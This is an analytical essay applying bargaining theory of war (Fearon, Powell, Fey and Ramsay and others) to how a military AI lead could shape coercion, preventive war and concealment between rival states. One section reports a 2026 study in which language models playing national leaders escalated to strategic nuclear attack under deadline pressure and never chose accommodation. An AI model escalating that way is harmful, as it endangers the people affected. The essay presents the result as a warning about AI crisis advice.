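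Kroenig's sample is also effectively smaller than 52 observations, because one side's success usually means the other's failure. It contains only 26 contests, some of them from the same crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann have more cases, but many are threats over issues for which nobody would have considered using nuclear weapons.

The historian Francis Gavin objected to both approaches in a 2014 exchange. He thought close study of the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962 would reveal more than a large dataset of mostly lesser crises. Despite their disagreement, Kroenig, Sechser and Fuhrmann replied jointly that statistics can help show whether a pattern holds beyond a few famous cases.

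*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) points out that crises aren't a random sample of disputes, which is a problem for either method. If a state with a weaker arsenal enters a crisis only when it cares unusually strongly about the issue, the record of past crises will understate the value of nuclear superiority.

On balance, the evidence is consistent with a lower D giving some advantage, but it is too thin to estimate the size of that advantage. It also relies on warhead counts, whereas an AI lead would mostly change how many of the rival's weapons survived an attack and got through defenses.

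### Where an AI lead would still bring leverage

A rival with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector can't impose these costs, so the earlier results still apply. A leader with a 0.66 chance of winning can expect between 0.56 and 0.76 of the prize.

Fearon expects AI to help a state facing a nuclear rival take or hold marginal territory, meaning land that neither side needs for its survival. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, similarly expect a state with far better AI to win proxy wars and dominate distant regions, while its nuclear rivals remain safe at home. They argue that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably couldn't use nuclear threats to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

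Low stakes don't automatically make a threat credible, because D measures damage relative to the prize. If the prize is worth a tenth as much, D rises from 5 to 50. The leader therefore gains leverage only if the chance of retaliation is very small. Suppose a war over a minor territory has a 0.2% chance of becoming nuclear. With D at 50 for both sides, this risk doubles each side's expected war costs from 0.1 to 0.2. The leader's threat of war is then credible only if p exceeds 0.7, so a leader with a 0.66 chance of winning can't obtain anything by threatening.

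The leader could still gain from a fait accompli, since the rival would then have to start the war. At p = 0.66, the rival would let the leader take up to 0.86 of the prize. Without the AI lead the limit would be 0.7, so the lead adds 0.16, the same as if neither side had nuclear weapons. This works only if the rival doesn't see the loss as a first step toward losing something vital.

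## When the rival expects to grow weaker

In month 0 of the fielding example, the leader has better AI but hasn't equipped any units with it, so a war would still be an even contest. By month 9, the leader's chance of winning may be 0.66. A rival that sees this coming can fight now at even odds or bargain later from a weaker position. A war it starts for that reason is called a preventive war.

The leader could promise not to exploit its future strength, but it would gain by breaking that promise later. This commitment problem can arise without secrets or unusual greed. In Fearon's version, each state understands the other's aims perfectly and both want to avoid the costs of war.

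### Fearon's condition

In Fearon's model, the two states bargain over a prize in a series of periods. The prize yields benefits worth 1 in each period, and both states value the next period's benefits at a fraction δ of this period's, so the whole prize is worth 1/(1 − δ). In each period the leader takes a share, and the rival either accepts this or fights. A war settles the division for good. The leader's chance of winning a war is p₁ in the first period and p₂ in every later one. The rival's cost of war, c_B, is measured in units of one period's benefits.

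- If the rival fights at once, it expects (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c_B.
- From the second period on, the leader takes the most the rival will accept without fighting, p₂ + c_B(1 − δ). Multiplying by (1 − δ) spreads the one-off cost of a war over all later periods.
- To prevent a war in the first period, the most the leader can do is let the rival have the whole prize for that period. Peace is then worth 1 + δ(1 − p₂ − c_B(1 − δ))/(1 − δ) to the rival.

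Fighting is worth more than peace, even with this largest possible concession, when

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ is 0.9, which would suit periods of about a year. The whole prize is then worth ten times the benefits of one period, and if war costs a tenth of the prize's value, c_B is 1. The right-hand side is 0.01, so if p₁ is 0.5, war follows when p₂ exceeds 0.57.

The nine-month lead raises the leader's chance of winning, p₂, to 0.56 if m is 1, just below the limit, and to 0.66 if m is 3, well above it. Fighting now is worth 4 to the rival (half of 10, minus 1). If p₂ is 0.56, peace can be worth up to 4.1 to the rival, slightly more than fighting. If p₂ is 0.66, the rival keeps only 0.24 in each later period, so peace is worth at most 3.2, less than fighting.

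The second result is less reassuring than it looks, because a state that expects to be stronger within a year would have to start by giving up most of what it holds. To make peace worth 4, the leader must let the rival have about nine-tenths of the prize in the first period.

With nuclear costs of five times the whole prize, c_B is 50 and p₂ would have to exceed 1.11, so no shift is large enough to cause war. Even a small risk that the war turns nuclear can be enough to deter the rival. From here on, values are given as fractions of the whole prize. Fighting at even odds is worth 0.5 minus the rival's costs. Peace is worth at least 0.1 if the rival gets everything for one period, even if it then loses everything. War is therefore better for the rival only if its expected costs are below 0.4. If ordinary costs are 0.1 and nuclear damage is 5, the chance of nuclear damage can be at most 6%.

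A government that feared for its survival might accept more risk than that, because it would have more at stake. If nuclear damage were only equal to the prize, the limit would be 30%.

Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears being attacked. In his example, the United States had no reason to fear an Iraqi invasion, but fought over Kuwait to stop Iraq from gaining leverage over oil importers. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would support Slav nationalism in the Balkans and weaken Austria-Hungary from within. Even if Russia had promised restraint, Austria would have had to put up with a more assertive Russian policy once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war by itself, since they at first hoped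 that Russia would back down.

### Who gains from the later peace

The limit of 0.57 depends heavily on an assumption about later bargaining. In Fearon's game, the leader always gets the whole saving from avoiding war, so the rival never does better than its war value. For very patient states, the condition then implies that almost any lasting shift in power leads to war. Other bargaining rules give the rival more reason to wait.

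| Who gets the saving later | Rival's later share if p₂ = 0.66 | War if p₂ exceeds | The same, if the even split stays in place for the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Split evenly | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| The rival | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The plausible range for the nine-month lead is 0.56 to 0.69. If the states will split the saving evenly, the lead causes a preventive war only near the top of that range, or if the leader can't make concessions early. If the rival will get the saving, the lead doesn't cause a preventive war.

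If the leader can't change the division without the rival's consent and will stay below the 0.6 threshold, the rival has no reason to attack, because the terms of peace won't get worse for it.

### Powell's general condition

Powell found a condition that doesn't depend on who makes the offers. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and the declining state can each secure by fighting, and B the value of everything they are dividing. War is unavoidable if

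δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left-hand side is the growth in what the rising state can secure by fighting, and the right-hand side is the saving from avoiding war. In the example, each state can secure 0.4 now and the saving is 0.2. If p₂ is 0.66, the leader will be able to secure 0.56, which is worth 0.50 today. The growth is then 0.10, less than the saving, so some peaceful deal remains possible. The growth exceeds 0.2 once p₂ passes 0.77, so 0.77 is also the highest limit in the table.

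A shift in power guarantees war only if it is both large and rapid. When war destroys a fraction d of the prize and the states are very patient, Powell's condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning from one period to the next. If d is 0.2, that chance has to rise by more than 25 percentage points in a single period.

Powell uses the condition to connect problems that look different, including the advantage of striking first. Suppose the leader wins with probability p_f if it attacks first and p_s if the rival does. Fearon shows that a division can keep the peace only if it lies between p_f − c_A and p_s + c_B, and no such division exists if p_f − p_s exceeds the combined war costs. AI could create this kind of advantage, because a cyberattack through flaws that the other side hasn't found works best as a surprise. If the leader would win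 with probability 0.62 by attacking first and 0.38 by waiting to be attacked, the difference of 0.24 exceeds the combined costs of 0.2. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which in Powell's terms is a sudden shift in power. Fearon doubts that governments often face so extreme a case. Even in July 1914, he finds no leaders who thought that one side would want to attack whatever they agreed. He expects first-strike advantages mostly to narrow the range of workable deals.

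Another problem arises when the prize is itself a source of military power. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns thought he would use them to press for more. Powell treats Czechoslovakia during the Munich Crisis as a similar case. But a state need not refuse every concession that strengthens its opponent, according to a 1996 model of Fearon's that Powell describes. If each small concession shifts the odds only a little, the stronger state takes the territory gradually and the other never has enough reason to fight. War requires a jump in the odds, which Powell calculates must be at least d/(1 − d), or 25 percentage points if d is 0.2.

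For AI, that means a rival could let some export controls lapse or give up one chip factory among many without a war. It would have more reason to fight over a single facility that its armed forces couldn't do without.

Even without a shift in power, the yearly cost of arming can make war look better than peace. Powell gives the example of President Eisenhower, who wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If keeping up in an AI arms race cost the rival 0.15 of the prize, an even split would be worth 0.35 to it, less than the 0.4 it would expect from a war that ended the race.

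### Slow, temporary and doubtful shifts

Powell's condition compares one period with the next, so it can miss a slow shift over many years. Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, showed that such shifts can also lead to war. Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises by 7 percentage points a year for five years, from 0.5 to 0.85, and δ is 0.97 because both governments are patient. No single year's change meets Powell's condition. But the leader can secure 0.75 by fighting in five years, which is worth 0.64 today, and the rival can secure 0.4 by fighting now. Together, 0.64 and 0.4 exceed the whole prize, so no peaceful division can satisfy both.

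If the governments were less patient, with δ at 0.9, the same five-year shift would leave room for a deal, because the leader's future gains would be worth only 0.44 today. A long, steady AI lead is therefore most dangerous between governments that plan far ahead.

Fearon's formula also assumes that the shift lasts, whereas in the fielding example the leader's advantage disappears by month 45. A rival that expects to recover has a reason to wait instead of fighting. Suppose the advantage lasts for one period and the odds then return to even. If the rival gets the whole prize in the first period of Fearon's game, its worst outcome is to get nothing in the next period and 0.4 in each period after that. That is worth 0.42 today, slightly more than fighting. If the advantage lasts for two periods, the worst outcome is worth 0.39 and fighting is slightly better. So a year of weakness wouldn't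 cause a war in this example, but several years could. The leader might also use a temporary advantage to win something permanent, which would make the shift more like a lasting one.

States often can't tell whether a shift in power is coming. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) notes that most large, rapid shifts come from a decision to arm. If an opponent can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming, and peace holds. If the opponent can't see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret, and the opponent may attack on ambiguous evidence, sometimes when the state isn't arming at all. Debs and Monteiro use this argument to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

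The first half of this argument applies poorly to AI, because a government wants advanced AI for its economy as well as its army and won't easily give it up to reassure a rival. The second half applies better. Suppose the rival thinks the leader's chance of winning a war will either rise to 0.66 or stay at 0.5. Under Fearon's bargaining rule, the rival attacks if it thinks the probability of that rise is above about 41%. Two governments with the same intelligence reports could easily make estimates on different sides of that figure.

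*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives reasons to think China would foresee a shift in power toward the United States and reasons to think it would not. Chinese intelligence would probably follow American AI closely, and American security is unlikely to keep it out. But more of the influential people in China seem to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might not see the shift coming until it was too late to fight at even odds, which would lower the risk of preventive war.

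### Bargaining over power itself

A rising state whose future strength frightens its rival could offer to limit that strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) adds this possibility to the standard model. The two states divide both the prize and the resources that determine the odds of winning a war. Each agreement on resources fixes the odds for the next period, so the rising state can limit its future strength by giving up some of its resources. In this model war never happens, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been.

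States have made such deals. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones when its fleet was on course to overtake Britain's. In the 18th century, the French minister Choiseul rebuilt France's navy to only two-thirds the size of Britain's, to avoid provoking an attack. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than it looks, because governments may never start programmes that they expect to cause trouble.

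In the AI example with m at 3, the leader would have to cut its lead from nine months to a little over three to bring p₂ below 0.57. It could do this by sharing models with the rival or by fielding AI more slowly.

Chadefaux also explains why such offers fail. Several of the reasons apply to AI:

- Some capabilities are hard to hand over, such as training, knowledge and doctrine. He thinks this matters less than it seems, since they mostly multiply material forces that a state can limit. A cap on drones or chips would still restrain a leader that kept its know-how. But improving algorithms would wear away the effect of a cap on chips.
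- Some capabilities come in large units. A state can't give up half of its first nuclear weapon, and a single AI breakthrough might be equally hard to divide.
- The same resource may produce both wealth and military power. Few governments would give up economic growth just to reassure a neighbour.
- A state that weakens itself for one rival's benefit is also weaker against everyone else.
- Domestic opponents may punish the concession. After Japan's prime minister Hamaguchi signed a naval agreement in 1930, he was the target of an assassination attempt.

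Unequal patience can also prevent a deal when the resources that bring power are the same ones the states want for their own sake. The rising state has to give up a lot now in return for more later, and an impatient government won't do that. Chadefaux suggests that the most dangerous combination may be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, because autocrats can often look further ahead. If that held up, it would be worrying for the United States and China, but he points out that nobody can observe how much a government values the future.

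### Evidence from experiments

It is hard to test the model on past wars, because governments that start a war for some other reason often say they had to act before it was too late. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by letting the researcher decide when power shifts. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), Quek found that a commitment problem sharply increased conflict between participants. This result supports the idea that people respond to the incentive in the model, but it can't show how often governments would fight, since participants risk small sums of money and don't answer to generals or voters.

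Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, replaced the human participants with language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games were open-ended and 12 had a deadline.

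The deadline made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three-quarters of those with a deadline. One model that had been passive in open-ended games became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it would otherwise have lost at the deadline.

A deadline isn't a shift in power, though this behaviour resembles that of a declining state with little time left. The win rates also don't show how often a declining side chose war over a deal that would have satisfied it. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under severe pressure, so the games provide little evidence about whether concessions can avert a preventive war. The models also learned about crises from human writing, including the theories Payne compares them with. The results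 are more useful as a warning about asking language models for advice in a crisis than as evidence about how states behave.

### Which side would attack

People who worry about preventive war over AI usually imagine the rival attacking before the leader pulls away. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument this way and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the variables that shape preventive pressure and apply them to three AGI scenarios. They, however, judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

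In the worked example, the leader is the declining side after month 9, because the rival is catching up. If both states take 36 months to equip their forces, the decline is slow. With m at 3, the leader can secure 0.56 by fighting at its peak, and the rival can secure 0.4 by fighting three years later, which is worth 0.29 today. Because 0.56 and 0.29 add up to 0.85, which is less than 1, a deal is possible.

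If both states can equip everyone in 12 months, the leader's chance of winning is 0.84 in month 9 and falls back to 0.5 a year later. The leader can then secure 0.74 by fighting at once, while the rival's 0.4 in a year is worth 0.36 today. These add up to 1.10, more than the whole prize, so Powell's condition holds and no deal can prevent the leader from attacking. Faster fielding therefore makes an AI lead more dangerous because it makes the lead both larger and shorter.

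Even a small risk of nuclear war would change this result. If nuclear war would do damage worth 5 to each side, a chance of just over 1% would bring the total back below 1. The danger is greatest when the state catching up has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector.

All these calculations also assume that a war settles matters permanently. An attack that only set back the other side's AI by a year would be worth much less, because the attacker would soon face the same choice again, against an angrier opponent. Proposals to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage have a similar problem, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* finds that the threat is not credible.

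### Promises of restraint

A leader that wants to keep its lead can try to convince the rival that it won't abuse that lead. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this. The rival fears what they call "trampling", in which a state uses an AI-enabled advantage to threaten another country's survival. They define restraint as deciding not to do this despite being able to. They argue that restraint is in America's own interest, because even a war that the United States would probably win could be extremely damaging.

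They identify two difficulties. The first is that a penalty large enough to deter a broken promise today may look trivial to a state that AI has made much richer and stronger. In the example with m at 3, an unrestrained leader would take 0.76 of the prize. The rival would choose peace if it could count on keeping a third, which leaves the leader two thirds, so the penalty for breaking the promise must be at least 0.09 in each later period. If AI made the leader certain to win, an unrestrained leader would take everything, and the necessary penalty would rise to 0.33.

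The other difficulty is that intentions change. The officials who make a promise may leave office, or may want more once they have more power. A signal that proves today's government is peaceful doesn't prove much about the one that will control the AI in five years.

Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a public promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain from it. Other states can usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but that works poorly against a state that no longer needs their cooperation.

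Still, a promise can help prevent war even if the rival isn't sure the leader will keep it. The rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample the rival. It may also expect to catch up, so that restraint has to last only until then. In the example, suppose the rival thinks the leader will either honour a promise to keep to an even split or take all it can. Keeping the peace then takes much less trust if the expected lead is modest than if it is decisive. Provided the leader has also made the largest possible concession in the first period, the rival prefers peace if it puts the chance of honesty above about 36% when p₂ is 0.66, or above 67% when the leader will be certain to win.

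### Could AI make commitments more credible?

A human government can't prove what it will want in ten years. In principle, an AI system could be easier to bind, because its developer can train it to refuse certain orders and others can test whether it does. Patell and Guest consider, among other measures, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave.

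The weakness is that the government could retrain the model or use a different one. An inspector who tested one copy would learn nothing about a second copy on a classified network. The rival would also have to trust the model to behave as trained in a war, when the orders and the pressure would be unlike anything in the tests.

Patell and Guest distinguish signals, which work by imposing losses, from what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling very difficult or impossible. A rival doesn't have to trust the intentions of a leader that can't trample it. One such guarantee would be hardware that prevents a state from building AI with certain capabilities. Patell and Guest treat others, including escrow mechanisms and automatic degradation, as speculative, partly because the technology for them doesn't exist yet.

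How quickly the leader could undo a commitment probably matters more than whether the commitment involves AI. In the 1920s, a navy that scrapped its battleships needed years to replace them, and its rivals could watch the shipyards. A government could restore a deleted model from a hidden copy in hours. Limits on data centres and deployed weapons are closer to the naval case, because breaking them takes time and leaves visible traces. AI could give the rival more warning by searching satellite images and shipping records for signs of cheating on such limits. But the rival would need monitoring tools that it trusted, and the leader would have the best ones.

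## When the rival's true AI capability is unknown

Most of the calculations so far use the same estimate of the leader's chance of winning for both governments. In practice, the two are unlikely to agree on one. Each can count the other's ships, but it can't see how good the other's best unreleased model is, or whether the troops who have it use it well.

Each side bargains on its own estimate. Let p_L be the leader's estimate of its chance of winning, and p_R the rival's estimate of that same chance. The leader wants at least p_L − c_A and the rival concedes at most p_R + c_B, so the width of the bargaining range is

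c_A + c_B − (p_L − p_R)

With costs of 0.1 each, no deal is possible once the leader's estimate exceeds the rival's by more than 0.2.

| Leader's estimate of its chance | Rival's estimate of the leader's chance | Least the leader accepts | Most the rival concedes | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | no range |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

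Political scientists call the situation in the second row mutual optimism, because each side rates its own chances more highly than its opponent does. AI could easily produce a gap that large. In month 36 of the fielding example, suppose the leader believes the rival has no AI in its forces, but the rival has secretly equipped three-quarters of them. With m at 3, the leader puts its chance of winning at 0.89 and wants at least 0.79. The rival knows the true figure is 0.60 and will concede at most 0.70.

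In the third row, both sides are pessimistic by the same amount, and the range more than doubles. The wider range makes a deal easier to find but gives the two sides more to argue over. A frightened rival might concede 0.85 to a leader that privately expects an even fight.

### Should a willingness to fight change minds?

Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), object that mutual optimism shouldn't lead rational governments to fight. If the rival is willing to fight, the state with the AI lead should consider what the rival might know and lower its estimate of its own chance of winning.

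They illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins. Alice might want to play with a 4, 5 or 6, since those rolls beat an average opponent. But if Bob thinks the same way, he agrees to play only when he has at least a 4, so Alice can't win with a 4 and should play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob reasons the same way, so a 5 can't win either, and both would play only with a 6. They would then always tie, which isn't worth the fee, so they never play.

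The general proof starts with all the cases in which both sides choose war. In those cases, each side must on average expect its chance of winning to exceed its share of a settlement by at least its war costs. But the two chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the two shares. Adding the two conditions together would therefore require 1 to be at least 1 plus the combined war costs, which is impossible. Fey and Ramsay find that the result still holds under some failures of reasoning, such as when governments ignore bad news.

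The proof assumes that war needs the consent of both sides and that either side can have a settlement instead. Fey and Ramsay chose this assumption to isolate the effect of optimism and don't claim that every crisis fits it. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar reply that the assumption produces the result. They analyse a game in which the state content with the present division can always reopen talks before a war begins. That state never has to concede anything, because its opponent can't fight without its consent. In the running example, the rival could keep its half of the prize even if AI made the leader certain to win.

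Slantchev and Tarar also show that a state can remain optimistic after its offer is refused. In one of their examples, a state thinks its opponent's chance of winning is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and war costs each side 0.1. If the state gives the middle value a one-in-three chance and the highest less than 40%, it starts with an offer that only the weakest opponent would accept. A refusal rules out that opponent, but the state's next offer would still be one that the strongest would reject.

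A government may also misread why its opponent is willing to fight. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, points out that a state may fight because it cares a great deal about the outcome, even if it expects to lose. Its willingness to fight is then weak evidence of its strength. When Russia mobilised in July 1914, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. Debs argues that Russian officials lacked confidence in victory but had high resolve. Likewise, a rival that stands firm against an AI leader could have a secret weapon, or it could have a great deal to lose.

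Fey and Ramsay, who raised the original objection, later gave a different reason to think mutual optimism is less important. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) lets either side start a war alone. In one example, the countries may have an unproven technology, like poison gas in the First World War. Each country is equally likely to be able to attack with it, only defend against it, or do neither. An attacker beats an unprotected country 90% of the time but loses to a protected one 70% of the time, and all other pairings are even. If the cost of war is low enough, only countries that can attack start wars. Two countries that can only defend are both optimistic, but neither attacks. A country that can attack does go to war with an unprotected one, even though the unprotected country is pessimistic.

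War is possible even when everyone is pessimistic. In their second example, two types of country are evenly matched, and each beats a third, vulnerable type 65% of the time. With costs of 0.1, fighting an unknown opponent is worth at most 0.45, less than an even split. But if a government expects every opponent except the vulnerable type to attack, its own decision matters only against that type. Attacking a vulnerable opponent is worth 0.55, so the government attacks. Peace is also possible with the same numbers, if each side expects the other to hold back. A wide bargaining range therefore doesn't guarantee that the two sides will settle.

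The original objection is still right that an AI leader should wonder what it has missed when it finds a supposedly weak rival ready to fight. But Fearon's evidence suggests that governments rarely do this, so it would be unwise to rely on the leader's government to do it.

### A safe demand or a risky one

Slantchev and Tarar's main reply is that mutual optimism leads to war through a gamble. A state unsure of its opponent's strength can ask for little and be certain of a deal, or ask for more and risk a refusal.

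Suppose the leader can't tell whether its rival is weak or strong, and would win a war with probability 0.8 against a weak rival and 0.5 against a strong one. In the fielding example, the leader's chance of winning reaches about 0.8 if it alone doubles its fielding speed and m is 3. A strong rival could be one that has secretly kept pace. Assume for now that a refusal leads to war.

- A strong rival concedes up to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. A weak one would concede that too, so a demand of 0.6 is safe.
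- A weak rival concedes up to 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. A strong rival would fight over that demand, and the war would be worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the leader.

If w is the probability that the rival is weak, the risky demand is better for the leader when

0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) > 0.6

which means that w must exceed 0.4.

| Leader's belief that the rival is weak | Best demand | Chance of war | Leader's average result |
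|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 39% | 0.6 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 41% | 0.9 | 59% | 0.605 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 10% | 0.85 |

A two-percentage-point change in the leader's belief raises its demand from 0.6 to 0.9 and the chance of war from zero to 59%. On average, the leader gains only 0.005, while the two states together lose 0.118 in war costs. One new intelligence report could cause that change in belief.

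The safe demand of 0.6 is also what the leader could have taken from an evenly matched rival, so below the 40% mark its AI lead gives it no leverage, however large the lead really is. A weak rival keeps 0.4 under the safe demand and only 0.1 under the risky one. It gains 0.3 by being mistaken for strong, which is a good reason to keep its AI programme secret.

The leader does better with the risky demand when w, the probability it assigns to the rival being weak, exceeds C/(C + G). Here C is the two sides' combined war costs, and G is the difference between the leader's odds of winning against a weak rival and against a strong one. In the original example, this threshold is 40%. If the leader's odds against a weak rival were only 0.66, the threshold would rise to 56%, because the leader would have less to gain from the risky demand. Nuclear weapons also make the leader more cautious. In the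 original example, a 1% chance that war does nuclear damage of 5 to each side would raise C from 0.2 to 0.3 and the threshold to 50%.

These results apply to a fait accompli, or to an ultimatum that the leader can't withdraw. If a refusal leaves the present division in place, the leader has to decide again whether to fight. It would do better to keep its half than to fight a strong rival, so if only strong rivals refused, it would always back down, and weak rivals would then refuse too.

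Suppose the leader thinks the rival is equally likely to be weak or strong, and demands 0.7. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, all strong rivals refuse, and half of weak rivals bluff by refusing too. The leader fights after half of these refusals, so the chance of war is about 38%. The leader gets its 0.7 only a quarter of the time.

### Hidden strength and hidden resolve

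A different bargaining procedure might avoid these wars. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), ask whether any procedure could guarantee peace, whatever the order of offers and with or without a mediator. They use the revelation principle from economics. Under this principle, every negotiation has an equivalent arrangement in which each side privately reports its secrets to a mediator, who applies a fixed rule that gives neither side a reason to lie. If no such rule can guarantee peace, no negotiation can either.

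Whether the two sides can settle without war depends on which information is private. Suppose both know that the leader has a 0.66 chance of winning a war, but neither knows how bad the war would be for the other. A mediator can then propose a split of 0.66 to 0.34. Each side accepts, however bad war would be for it, because it gets a share equal to its chance of winning without having to fight.

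However, such a settlement can't give more resolute governments better terms, because less resolute ones would imitate them to get the same terms. Fey and Ramsay prove that a government can do better by being more resolute only in a negotiation that carries some risk of war.

Secrets about strength cause more trouble because one side's strength affects what war is worth to the other. In the example, the rival may be strong, so a guaranteed peace must give it at least 0.4, leaving the leader at most 0.6. The leader's average value for war is 0.4 + 0.3w, where w is the probability it assigns to the rival being weak. If w is above two-thirds, the leader expects more than 0.6 from war, and no mediator or sequence of offers can guarantee peace.

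When w is between 40% and 67%, a guaranteed peace is possible, but a leader that controls the negotiation would rather gamble on a larger demand. At a w of 50%, for example, the leader and both types of rival would accept any share for the leader between 0.55 and 0.6 rather than fight. A mediator could propose 0.58, whereas a leader free to set the terms would demand 0.9 and accept a 50% chance of war.

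Fey and Ramsay note that an outside power could also pay for peace. If the leader is 90% sure that the rival is weak, it needs at least 0.67 of the prize to give up the option of war, but the rival may refuse to concede more than 0.6. The outside power would then have to contribute the missing 0.07.

If war is costly enough, some settlement is acceptable to everyone without a subsidy. With the 1% nuclear risk described above, even a leader certain that the rival was weak would accept 0.65 to avoid war, and a strong rival would concede that much. The leader may still prefer to gamble on a better settlement.

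Fey and Ramsay give a historical example of each kind of uncertainty. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office knew a fair amount about German armaments, but not how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria knew that Israel would defend itself, but not how well its forces would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. A hidden AI programme mainly creates uncertainty about military strength, as in the second example. Uncertainty about resolve may still matter more in a nuclear crisis, where resolve counts for more than conventional strength.

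### Why AI capability is hard to observe

Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues that AI is harder to count than missiles, partly because the important progress is in datasets, private code and computing clusters. Companies do much of the leading work, and their plans may differ from their governments'. A foreign intelligence service therefore has to follow several organisations, and even the leading country's own government may not know exactly what its companies have.

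Public information can make a rival's AI look weaker or stronger than it is. The best released model sets a minimum for what a country's developers can do, but they may be testing something much stronger. Algorithms can stay secret even when the data centres are visible, and outside estimates of computing power can be too high, as they usually were for Claude models. Published comparisons differ even for released models.

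Rendall and colleagues add that secret cyberattacks could distort a state's view of its own position. A government might enter a confrontation without knowing that an opponent had already broken into its systems. Both governments could then go to war expecting to win. A state could therefore have accurate figures on the other side's models and still misjudge the odds because it was wrong about its own defences. Rendall and colleagues also worry that AI would spread deception on a large scale and flood officials with data during a crisis.

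Kreps suggests verifying how much AI development is under way by tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use. These methods could reveal a large new data centre. They would be much less useful for finding out whether a new algorithm had doubled what an existing data centre could do, and fighting might be the first real test of that (see the section on what fighting reveals).

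### Whether to reveal an advantage

The leader gets no leverage from a capability that the rival doesn't know about. Revealing it may improve the leader's terms, but it also lets the rival prepare.

Suppose the leader has a secret cyber capability that raises its chance of winning from 0.66 to 0.8. The rival still believes the chance is 0.66 and concedes up to 0.76. If the leader revealed the capability, the rival would repair some of its weaknesses, leaving a fraction s of the 0.14 advantage. The rival would then concede 0.14 × s more.

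Concealment pays off if a war happens anyway, for example because of an accident or a crisis over something else. The leader would then have the full 0.14 advantage instead of the fraction that remained after repairs. If v is the probability of such a war, revealing the capability changes the leader's average result by

0.14 × (s − v)

The leader should therefore reveal the capability only if s, the share of its value that survives disclosure, is greater than v, the chance of war. A large drone force might keep 80% of its value after the rival has seen it, so the leader should reveal it unless the chance of war is at least 80%. A software flaw might keep only 5%, because the rival can fix it, so even a 10% chance of war would be enough reason to keep it secret.

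This makes it harder for a state to turn an AI lead into better terms. A nine-month lead would probably matter soonest in cyber operations, but many cyber advantages disappear once the target knows about them. The leading state could claim to have such an advantage without giving details, but it could make the same claim if it had none.

Developers can reveal part of what they know, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American post-quantum standards,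 which rely on different mathematics.

*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies won't publish their methods. Defenders know they should move to the new standards, but attackers get no instructions. The companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

A foreign government can follow the same advice. If an American agency had hoped to use the weaknesses to read that government's messages, the opportunity would shrink as the government changed its systems. Foreign researchers also learn from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find, and the companies pointed out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. In the calculation, s starts high for a rival that takes years to switch and falls toward zero as it finishes.

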